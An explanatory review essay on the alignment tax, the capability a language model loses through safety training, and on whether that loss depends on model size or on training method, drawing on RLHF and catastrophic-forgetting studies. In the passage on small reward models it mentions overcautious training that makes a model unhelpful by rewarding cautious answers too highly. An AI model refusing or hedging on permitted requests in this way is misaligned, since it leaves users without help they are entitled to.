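# Does the Alignment Tax Depend on Model Size or on Training Method?

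## What the alignment tax is and how size and method can be told apart

The alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses when its developers train it to be safe. Developers usually teach a model most of its skills first and train it for safety later. The safety training might teach the model to decline requests for help with fraud, but also leave it slightly worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. Papers on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often call this loss the "safety tax".

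Early evidence suggested that the alignment tax depends on model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiments, training on human preferences made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable and larger ones more capable. Small networks may lack the spare capacity to learn these preferences without losing other abilities. But developers also train small models differently from large ones, which could explain the loss.

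### How a model gets its skills and its safety

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not consistently answer questions or refuse them. All later training is called post-training.

The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. In safety training, many examples pair a harmful request with a refusal.

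Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes more steps. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. They measure the straying with the KL divergence:

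$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here P(y) is the probability of a response y under the model being trained, and Q(y) is its probability under the starting model. The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as training makes responses that were improbable under the starting model more likely. A coefficient, usually written β, sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward.

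Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using the starting model's probabilities as the reference.

A claim about "small models" can refer to their parameter count or their width. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and an "8B" model has about eight billion of them. Width is the number of values in the model's internal representation of each token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, lists a width of 4,096 for the 8B model and 16,384 for the 405B model, so the larger model has about fifty times the parameters but only four times the width. The parameters in a layer grow roughly with the square of the width, and the larger model also has about four times as many layers.

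The recipe is everything about training other than the parameter count, including the data, objective, order of stages, learning rate and number of updates. Different recipes can produce very different models from the same structure. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, see no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and earlier chat models.

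### The formula, and what moves the result

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters before or after safety training, D is a fixed suite of capability tests, and Φ is the model's score on that suite. A model that scores 70 before safety training and 66 after has an alignment tax of 4 points. If it scores 72 after, the tax is −2 points. A negative tax is usually called an alignment bonus.

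The measured tax depends on which model is used as the starting point. In the formula, θ_pre stands for the parameters of a pretrained model, but the experiments in the same paper start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which have already had plenty of post-training. Starting there is sensible for a company that wants to know how much ability an assistant will lose when safety data is added, but it leaves out whatever the assistant gained or lost on the way from its base model. Base models are poor at following instructions, so a test of that skill will probably show a gain from base model to safe assistant, even where the last step shows a tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) instead turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model, trains that model for safety, and measures the loss from the reasoning model's score.

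The choice of tests matters just as much, because the same kind of training can show a heavy tax, no tax or a bonus depending on which tests are reported. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen assistant on safety examples, it lost 7.0 points on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. It lost 1.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and none on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After the same kind of training, the Llama assistant lost 10.2 points on IFEval and gained 1.7 on GPQA.

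Prompting format is easier to overlook. Researchers often test a base model "few-shot", with several solved examples in the prompt. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, gives its base models five examples on MMLU and four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the safe assistant then takes the test without examples, the difference in scores mixes the effect of training with the effect of the examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, uses examples to diagnose the loss. If a few examples restore the score, safety training has suppressed the skill without erasing it. The guide calls only this recoverable loss an "alignment tax" and the other kind catastrophic forgetting, whereas the subtraction above counts both.

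Noise is also a problem, because many reported taxes are only a point or two. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The survey also avoids comparing numbers across papers whose protocols differ enough to change what the numbers measure, which is a good rule for alignment taxes too.

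Then there is the amount of safety that the training bought. In *Safety Tax*, one safety dataset, DirectRefusal, restored more safety than another, SafeChain, and cost more reasoning accuracy. Calling DirectRefusal the more expensive recipe would be premature, since it also delivered more. The same trouble arises between sizes. Sun and colleagues applied their supervised fine-tuning to three sizes of Qwen2.5 and scored the results on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to harmful requests (in their tables, higher is safer):

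| Model | StrongREJECT before | StrongREJECT after | MMLU points lost | IFEval points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 38.4 | 86.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 3B | 43.1 | 69.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 7B | 44.8 | 90.5 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

The 3B model seems to lose little on IFEval, but it also ended up much less safe than the other two, so its loss may be small partly because it acquired less safety. On MMLU, the smallest model lost least, possibly because it had less room to fall. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so guessing earns about 25 points, and the 0.5B model started at 37. Dividing each loss by the starting score changes the comparison again, with the 0.5B model losing 24% of its IFEval score and the 7B model 11%. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship between size and loss, but the table does show why a comparison needs a matched safety level, meaning that each model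 reaches the same score on the same safety test before the losses are compared.

### Other costs with the same name

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defined three taxes in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the drop in score defined above. The development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to human labellers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into an aligned one that is fit to release.

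If an aligned model can regain its old score by using more computing on each answer, Leike's performance tax can also be measured as the percentage of extra computing needed. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. This measure can be converted into money, but it may rank models differently than lost points do, because recovering four lost points might take one extra attempt in one model and twenty in another.

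The development tax depends on model size even when alignment doesn't reduce capability. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost about 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and thought that a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken similar effort. If so, alignment takes a larger share of a small model's budget. Alignment also adds delay, since the pipeline took OpenAI about nine months the first time and around three once the data and code existed.

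Other sources combine these kinds of alignment tax. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry includes extra developer time, extra computing and decreased performance, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the safety tax by both implementation complexity and loss of general capability. Some definitions differ more. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) uses "alignment tax" for an anticorrelation in which one benchmark score rises and another falls as models in a family grow. This compares models of different sizes rather than one model before and after alignment training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) defines its safety tax by refusals, which a test of skill can miss.

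### Why released models cannot settle it

Models released under the same family name vary a lot in how they were trained, so comparing the tax on a small one and a large one does not show how much of the difference is due to size.

The Qwen Team pretrained every size of Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which is roughly 60,000 tokens per parameter for the 0.6B model and 1,100 for the 32B model. This ratio may well affect how a model responds to later training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, after instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though both had the same number of parameters. Safety training may behave differently from instruction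 tuning, but the result is reason to worry about the fiftyfold difference in tokens per parameter between the two Qwen3 models.

Post-training also differs between sizes. The Qwen3 flagships went through four stages, including reinforcement learning, while for the smaller models the team used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. Comparing the tax on Qwen3-0.6B with the tax on a flagship therefore compares different training methods as well as different sizes.

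The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, also varies between models. Meta's peak rate in pretraining was 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 8B Llama 3 model, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70B and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the 405B, so the smallest model's peak rate was almost four times the largest model's. The Qwen Team likewise set each model's learning rate and batch size to the values predicted to be best for it.

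Size and method are hardest to tell apart when models need different amounts of safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8B model needed a higher share of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety. If the extra data reduces the small model's skill, both size and method contribute to the loss, because the model needed that data on account of its size. An experimenter can give both models the same data, which leaves the small one less safe, or bring both to the same safety level, which requires different data. Either design is defensible, but they measure different things, so a paper has to state which one it used.

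### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory trains a small model and a large model for safety, using two methods on each, and brings all four models to the same safety level. The figures below are invented.

| Points lost | Small model | Large model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Recipe B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Effect of recipe | 9 | 2 | |

The small model's alignment tax is 9 points higher than the large model's under recipe A, but only 2 points higher under recipe B. Switching from A to B lowers the tax by 9 points for the small model and 2 for the large one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. The interaction here is 9 − 2 = 7 points.

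Suppose an outsider sees only two of the four cells. If the small model got recipe A and the large one got recipe B, the gap is 12 − 1 = 11 points, which looks like a large effect of size. If the recipes are swapped, both models lose 3 points, and size seems not to matter.

Asking what share of the 11 points comes from size isn't very useful, because the answer depends on which change comes first. Starting from the small model with recipe A, enlarging the model lowers the tax by 9 points, and then changing the recipe lowers it by another 2. If the recipe is changed first, that change lowers the tax by 9 points and enlarging the model lowers it by 2. The share due to size is therefore either 9/11 or 2/11, and nothing in the data favours either order.

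The interaction between model size and training method also depends on whether losses are compared as differences or as ratios. The small model loses four times as much as the large one under A and three times as much under B, so the effect of size looks fairly stable in ratios. A developer who wants to know how many points a small model will lose needs the differences, while a theorist looking for a law might prefer ratios. Ratios stop making sense, however, if one of the models shows an alignment bonus.

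As in the table, the effect of a real training recipe can depend on model size. Meta found that finishing Llama 3's pretraining on small amounts of high-quality code and mathematics raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by 24.0%, while the 405B model hardly improved. This example involves a gain in skill and has nothing to do with safety.

### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test of size changes the parameter count and keeps the training recipe fixed. Canale, in a single-author preprint, asks for a model family with at least five sizes spanning a hundredfold range, all pretrained on the same data with the same method, and with base models available so that experimenters can apply one alignment procedure to all of them. Without these, he writes, "size and recipe are confounded". Each model should then reach the same safety target, with a limit on refusals of harmless requests so that a model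 can't pass by refusing everything. Experimenters should use the same capability suite and prompting format throughout and report negative taxes as negative numbers. A fair test of method holds the model fixed and changes one part of the recipe. To find out whether size and method interact, experimenters need to test each of several sizes under each of several recipes, preferably with repeated runs.

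No experiment can vary model size and hold everything else fixed. Pythia, a family of open models built for research, is about the cleanest set available for this comparison. Its sizes run from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them were trained on the same data in the same order. But the same 300 billion tokens come to about 4,300 per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, and equalizing that ratio would require training each size on a different amount of data. Canale therefore recommends plotting results against training compute and a capability score as well as parameters. Learning rates pose a similar problem, because a single rate may suit some sizes badly, while tuning the rate for each size changes the training recipe.

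Compute budgets can also make the effects of size and method hard to separate. Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia classifiers trained to withstand attacks. The original experimenters had tried to use similar compute at every size, so the smallest model got 60 rounds of training and the largest got 5. Only the four smallest sizes shared a schedule, which was too few to show how much the difference in rounds had distorted the trend with size.

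## Experiments that compare small and large models

The belief that the alignment tax is higher for small models comes in large part from two Anthropic papers, published in 2021 and 2022. Both used a family of seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with each model about four times the size of the one before. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, pretrained every size on 400 billion tokens of the same mixture of web text, books and Python code, and kept the ratio of width to number of layers constant. The family meets most of Canale's conditions for a fair test of size, although the number of training tokens per parameter ranged from about 31,000 for the smallest model to about 8 for the largest.

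### A prompt that hurt small models

Askell and colleagues first tested a very mild form of alignment, a prompt. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text before test questions and compared the models' scores with and without it.

On two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13B and 52B models noticeably better. HumanEval gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, then runs the code that the model writes. QuixBugs worked in much the same way in this experiment.

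A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so forgetting can't explain this result. Removing the prompt would have restored the small models' coding performance. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt confused the small models. Larger models are better at inferring from a few examples what kind of text should come next, so they could use the conversations in the prompt as guidance.

But whenever the researchers included the prompt, they also rewrote the task as a conversation, in which a user asks for help with a function and the assistant answers that it has already tested the code and knows it to be correct. Some of the small models' loss may come from this wording. The researchers also used a single, untuned temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is) for all the samples.

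On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small tax that did not vary significantly with model size. This tax is hard to interpret, because changing the spacing and punctuation of the passages moved the scores much more than the prompt did. So the same prompt, on the same family of models, produced a tax that depended on size in one kind of test but not in another.

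The prompt also reduced toxicity more in larger models. When the researchers gave their general-purpose models toxic text to continue, the bigger reductions in the toxicity of the continuations appeared at around 12 billion parameters. Because the prompt made less difference to the small models' safety on this measure, bringing every size to the same safety level would probably have widened the gap in coding. But the coding tests used versions of the models with extra Python training, so the two results aren't exactly comparable.

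### Training the prompt into the model

A 4,600-word prompt takes up space and computing every time someone uses the model. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. The training minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

C is the prompt, X is some text that follows it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The loss is zero when the model in training, without the prompt, assigns the same probabilities as the original model does with it.

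Context distillation is meant to have the same effect as putthe prompt in the model's context, which differs from the effect of fine-tuning on the prompt's text. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. Fine-tuning the model on that list instead raises the probability it assigns to such lists, but it won't predict that a new document begins with 64.

The researchers placed the prompt before samples of ordinary text and Stack Exchange questions and answers. At each position, they recorded the 52B model's 50 most probable next tokens and their probabilities, with one more category for all other tokens. They then fine-tuned models of every size to match those probabilities.

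In context distillation, the 52B model learned to reproduce its own behaviour under the prompt, while the smaller models learned to imitate a much larger model. The tax on Lambada was again small and roughly independent of size. Anthropic then used the distilled models as the starting point for RLHF.

### RLHF at seven sizes

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models with the same seven specifications to be helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In half of the project they picked the more helpful response, and in the other half they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

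The researchers compared the models before and after this training on seven tests, covering academic knowledge, school science, common sense, trivia and passage completion. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the average score fell for small models and rose for the 13B and 52B models. When it contained examples, the two largest models scored about the same as before training. The paper described "severe 'alignment taxes'" in the smaller models and bonuses in the larger ones.

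The average hides at least one exception. Without examples, the larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which asks for facts from memory.

Bai and colleagues placed the boundary between tax and bonus at about 10 billion parameters. But they tested no models between 2.7 billion and 13 billion, so the change could have come anywhere in that range. The test format probably also made the change look sharper. Four of the seven tests listed the possible answers in the question, which the researchers found helped large models and hurt small ones. They warned that the resulting curves could misleadingly suggest a sudden jump in ability.

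### More skill, or a better reading of the question?

The bonus in the large models seems to come more from interpreting the question better than from new skill. A base model often fails to infer what kind of answer a question calls for unless it is shown solved examples. If RLHF had added knowledge or reasoning ability, the trained models should have kept at least some of their lead when both versions saw examples, but they didn't. RLHF seems to have let the large models do without examples some of what they could already do with them. A wide gap remained between their scores with and without examples, and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, RLHF closed slightly less than half of that gap.

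The coding results support this reading. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models with extra Python training, using conversations that contained hardly any code. Scores on HumanEval fell for the smaller models and rose for the larger ones. But a prompt containing a few example conversations, some about code, improved the code model without RLHF by more than RLHF did. A prompt can't teach a model much programming, so most of the improvement probably came from making better use of what the model already knew.

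It is harder to tell what the small models lost. RLHF may have damaged a skill, or only made the models worse at recognising when to use it. Askell and colleagues' prompt had lowered small models' coding scores without damaging their skills. The RLHF models started from versions trained to act as if that prompt were present, so they may have inherited some of the confusion. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists, in a table of earlier studies, one by Kotha and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces without erasing the underlying ability.

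Sampling settings could explain another part of the loss in coding. RLHF narrows the range of answers a model gives, so a temperature that suits the original model may not suit the trained one. To rule this out, Bai and colleagues tried ten combinations of temperature and a cut-off on improbable words, and took the best result for each model. The RLHF model still did better, whether the models had one attempt at each problem or a hundred. But they ran this check only on the 52B models. They also left out the 3B code model, the size just below the supposed boundary, because its RLHF training was unstable.

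### Was the recipe really the same at every size?

The reported training settings were nearly uniform across model sizes, and Bai and colleagues list one set of values for the whole range. They set the learning rate to 1% of the pretraining rate, set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.001 and used each batch of responses once. They chose these values after trying a variety of others.

The KL penalty barely restrained the models. The divergence usually stayed below 100, which made the penalty less than 0.1 on the reward model's scale. A difference of 0.1 between two responses corresponds to people preferring the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, by contrast, mixed pretraining text into its reinforcement learning to protect test scores. The small models' tax was therefore measured in RLHF with very little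 protection against drift, and a stronger penalty might have changed it.

The feedback data are a more serious problem, because almost all the responses that crowdworkers compared came from 52B models. The reward model therefore learned to score a large model's writing, and it may be less accurate on the different text that a small model writes. RLHF could then have trained the small models toward worse responses for reasons that have little to do with their capacity. Bai and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote to their main result. They also found smaller models harder to keep stable during training, and thought the difference in writing was a likely cause.

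The mismatch can't have made the reward model useless, since crowdworkers preferred the small models after RLHF to the same models before it. But it could have added to the tax. A direct test would be to collect comparisons of each model's own responses, fit a separate reward model to each set, and repeat the RLHF training.

The size of the reward model might also have varied. In separate robustness experiments, Bai and colleagues trained each model once against a 52B reward model and once against a reward model of its own size. Training against the smaller reward models eventually gave poor results, as measured by the 52B one. When they list the settings for the main runs, they do not specify which arrangement they used. If each model had a reward model of its own size, the small models had a worse reward model as well as fewer parameters.

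Small reward models are also less accurate when goals conflict. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the 13M reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, compared with 1.5% for the 52B model. A small reward model that scores cautious answers too highly could train a language model to be unhelpful, and the drop in helpfulness would look like an effect of the language model's size.

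### How far the small models had to move

One might suppose that small models lose more because RLHF has to change them more. The robustness experiments suggest otherwise. In those runs, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$\text{gain in reward} \approx k\,\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

π is the model in training, π₀ is its starting point and k is a constant. Bai and colleagues explained the square root by considering a small change to the model. Doubling a small change roughly doubles the gain in reward, but it multiplies the divergence by four, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when the models are identical and grows with the square of the change. The gain in reward therefore follows the square root of the divergence.

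When models of different sizes were trained against the same reward model, small and large models diverged from their starting points by about the same amount for the same gain in reward. If that also held in the main runs, the same amount of divergence did more harm to small models. However, the relationship between reward and divergence was less steady for small models, and equal divergence doesn't necessarily mean equal change inside the network.

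RLHF also raised crowdworkers' ratings by roughly the same amount at each model size. This is better than comparing models that gained very different amounts, but the models weren't matched on safety, because the large ones had higher ratings both before and after RLHF.

### Why the 10-billion boundary may be out of date

The boundary of 10 billion parameters comes from models pretrained on 400 billion tokens. The Qwen Team pretrained every size of Qwen3 on about 90 times as many. The small models in Anthropic's experiments were weak by current standards, and some of the explanations for their tax, such as confusion over a long prompt, depend more on a model's ability than on its parameter count. If the tax depends on ability, the boundary is probably lower for current models.

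Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 are consistent with that view. Their models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters and lost little on MMLU. But the researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to models that were already assistants, which is too different from Anthropic's procedure to show whether the boundary has moved.

### Do larger models forget less?

Bai and colleagues attributed the difference between sizes to larger models being less prone to forgetting. They cited *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022), which mostly studied image classifiers.

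In the main experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained networks of several sizes on about 14 million labelled images. They then taught each network to tell apart five kinds of object, including aeroplanes, cats and deer (task A), and afterwards five others, including dogs, frogs and ships (task B). The smallest vision transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on task A while learning task B. The largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a percent.

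The comparison was fairer than most. The researchers varied the learning rate and length of training on task B, and plotted accuracy on both tasks throughout. For any accuracy on task B, they could then find the best accuracy on task A that each network had kept. This is like comparing models at a matched safety level, with task B in place of safety.

They also checked whether large networks seemed to forget less simply because they had learned task A better. They stopped training some pretrained networks early, so that these scored no higher on task A than networks without pretraining. The pretrained networks still forgot less. Among the networks without pretraining, larger size brought no clear benefit. The effect of size therefore depended on the training method, an interaction like the one in the invented example of recipes A and B.

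The rate of improvement also varied with the task. According to power laws the researchers fitted to pairs of tasks from other image collections, a vision transformer ten times larger would make about half as many errors on house numbers and 90% fewer on flowers. Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting, and they found no sign that it ever increased forgetting. Springer and colleagues' result for OLMo-1B suggests the opposite, which is one reason not to assume that image classifiers and language models behave alike.

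Another reason for caution is that the largest network Ramasesh and colleagues tested on images was smaller than the third-smallest of Anthropic's seven models. They reported similar behaviour in language models, using film reviews and Wikipedia, but called that work preliminary. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that a network's width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting. This is consistent with an effect of size, although width is not the same as parameter count.

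### A study that found the opposite

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger models forgot more. They fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model that had already been instruction-tuned, on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining judgements and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the model's general abilities and calculated the percentage fall from its original score. The average fall on MMLU over the five stages was 9.5% for the 1.1B model and 18.4% for the 7.1B model.

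Luo and colleagues suggested that the larger models lost more because they started from higher scores. The figures support this explanation, but the percentages are misleading because guessing earns about 25 points on RACE, the reading test used in the study, as it does on MMLU. The last column below recalculates the loss as the share of each model's reading score above 25 that was gone by the end of training.

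| BLOOMZ model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after | Reading score above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

On MMLU, all four models finished at about chance. The 1.1B model started only two points above chance, so it could lose very little. The 7.1B model started eight points above chance and lost nearly all of that margin. These scores can't show which size is more prone to forgetting.

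The reading scores are more informative because every model began well above chance. The 7.1B model lost more raw points than the 1.1B model (15.7 against 9.5), but a smaller share of its initial margin above chance. Measured as a share of that margin, losses on the study's six reasoning tests, which have two to five options each, were roughly 50%, 29%, 47% and 44% from the smallest model to the largest, with no clear trend. Luo and colleagues' finding that larger models forget more therefore depends heavily on how they counted the loss.

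Even within this one study, the training differed slightly between sizes. Luo and colleagues used a fixed batch of four examples on each graphics processor, with eight processors for most models and four for those of about a billion parameters. Unless they compensated in some other way, the smallest models had half the batch size and twice as many updates, at the same learning rate. This would probably make small models forget more, so it doesn't explain why their percentage losses were lower.

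In the same study, Luo and colleagues compared two models of the same size, the base model LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. After further training on the five tasks, LLaMA's MMLU score fell by an average of 34.6% and Alpaca's by 18.1%. On the reasoning tests, LLaMA's score fell by 31.3% and Alpaca's by 7.6%. The difference between the two MMLU declines, about 16 points, is nearly twice the difference between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

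Earlier instruction tuning didn't always help, though. BLOOMZ-7.1B, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM-7.1B, had a larger average fall on MMLU than its base model, at 18.4% against 13.5%. BLOOMZ again started from a higher score, but it also lost a larger share of its reading score above chance, 66% against 51%. Earlier training can therefore greatly affect how much a model of a given size forgets, and whether it forgets more or less depends on what that training was.

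## Theories and fitted laws for the effect of size

Experiments on small and large models give conflicting results about how much size matters, and they don't establish why it would matter. Three preprints from 2026 try to express the relationship as a formula. One derives the alignment tax from the geometry of a model's internal representations, another looks for a critical size in public benchmark scores, and the third fits power laws to the amount of safety training that models of different sizes need.

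### Overlap from lack of room

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which is that language models represent concepts as directions. At any layer, a model of width d represents a token as d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Moving the point in one direction might make a refusal more likely, and moving it in another might make the next step of a calculation more accurate.

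The safety direction, v\*, is the direction in which a representation becomes safer. Each capability has a direction, c, in which a small movement raises its score fastest. The capability subspace is the span of these capability directions. Safety training shifts the representation by δ. The length of δ can't exceed a budget B, which stands in for the KL penalty. The gain in safety is how far δ moves the representation along v\*, and the change in a capability is how far δ moves it along that capability's direction.

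The tax rate τ measures how much of the safety direction lies inside the capability subspace:

$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v^* \rVert^2$$

P_C v\* is the projection of the safety direction onto the capability subspace, and τ is the square of its length. If the safety direction is perpendicular to every capability, τ is 0 and training can raise safety without affecting them. If it lies entirely inside the subspace, τ is 1. With a single capability at an angle α to the safety direction, τ equals cos²α.

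A developer who wants no capability to change can use only the part of v\* that lies outside the subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem, that part has length √(1 − τ), so the largest safety gain available at no capability change is

$$\Delta_S^{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

Safety and a capability can overlap for two reasons. They may draw on the same skill, as when persuasive writing and manipulation both require a model to work out what the reader believes. Young expects this overlap to remain at any width, and τ₀ is its contribution to the tax rate. Unrelated features can also overlap because a space with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to represent far more features than that, an arrangement known as superposition.

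The overlap that comes from lack of room is easy to calculate if unrelated features point in random directions. Choose the axes so that the safety direction is the first one. An unrelated capability is then a random arrow of length 1. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each of them averages 1/d. The first squared coordinate is the squared overlap with safety. Each unrelated capability therefore adds about 1/d to the tax rate, and m′ of them add m′/d:

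$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

Suppose that τ₀ is 0.04 and that 50 capabilities overlap with safety only because the model lacks room. At a width of 1,024, the tax rate is 0.04 + 50/1,024, or about 0.089. At a width of 8,192, it is about 0.046. The tax rate almost halves, but the safety gain available without changing capability rises only from 0.955B to 0.977B. When τ is small, √(1 − τ) is close to 1 − τ/2, so even a large proportional cut in the tax rate adds little to the safety gain.

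Parameter count matters even less, because width grows slowly as parameters are added. With the same invented values of τ₀ and m′, the free safety gain would be 0.974B in Llama 3 8B and 0.978B in Llama 3 405B.

Increasing width does not help if the number of overlapping capabilities grows in proportion to it. A larger model may well have more skills to protect, and these can use up the added width. The table continues the example with three assumptions about m′.

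| Assumption about m′ | m′ at width 1,024 | m′ at width 8,192 | τ at width 1,024 | τ at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50 | 50 | 0.089 | 0.046 |
| Grows with the square root of width | 50 | 141 | 0.089 | 0.057 |
| Grows in proportion to width | 50 | 400 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Nobody knows which row describes real models, and it isn't clear how to count capabilities, since arithmetic could be one skill or a dozen. Under the theory, the tax may or may not fall with width, depending on a number that no one has measured.

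### Is the packing assumption realistic?

The 1/d term has some outside support. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress a long list of features into a much shorter vector and then recover them. When the networks represented all the features at once, the squared overlaps between features and the error in recovering them both shrank in inverse proportion to the vector's width. This held for a wide range of assumptions about how common each feature was. They also found that four families of open language models matched the predictions from these small networks.

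The toy model leaves out the transformer layers that process a language model's representations. Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps between features in general, without picking out a safety direction, so their results support the packing assumption but do not test the alignment tax. Overlap also does not always do much harm. Shi, Li and colleagues explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that when few features are active at once, a nonlinear readout can suppress the small interference between them.

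Young acknowledges that random packing is a simplification, because real models learn structured representations. The theory also describes only small movements near the starting model; the safety and capability directions may change after a large one. The theory links several earlier findings on how to reduce the tax, but Young doesn't count them as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable angle between "full conflict" and "no conflict" would fit them.

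The preprint contains no experiments but proposes measuring the tax rate for each task across a family of models. If the rate falls as width grows, the overlap came from lack of room. If it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic.

Such a trend could be hard to see with only a few models, because m′/d is an average. Suppose the 0.04 in the example comes from one capability whose overlap with safety is 0.2. At a width of 1,024, random packing would typically shift that overlap by about 0.03 in either direction, so its square could range from about 0.03 to 0.05. At a width of 8,192, the square would still vary by about 0.004 in either direction, compared with 0.006 for the whole m′/d term.

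### A squared projection has no sign

A more basic problem is that τ can't distinguish a tax from a bonus. For a single capability, Young derives the largest safety gain Δ_S that is possible for a given capability change Δ_C:

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

At α = 0 the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so Young's formula reduces to Δ_S = Δ_C. Safety and capability rise together, which is an alignment bonus. They conflict at 180 degrees, where the formula gives Δ_S = −Δ_C. This contradicts Young's description of an angle of zero as the hardest case, in which any gain in safety brings an almost equal loss of capability.

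The preprint's formulas count movement along v\* as a gain in safety. Its description of angle zero would make sense if v\* instead pointed towards danger and training moved the model backwards along it, because removing a dangerous skill would then also remove the capability that points the same way. The preprint's result on "negative tax" also contradicts that description. It allows improvements in capability to add to safety when the directions agree, which fits the formula.

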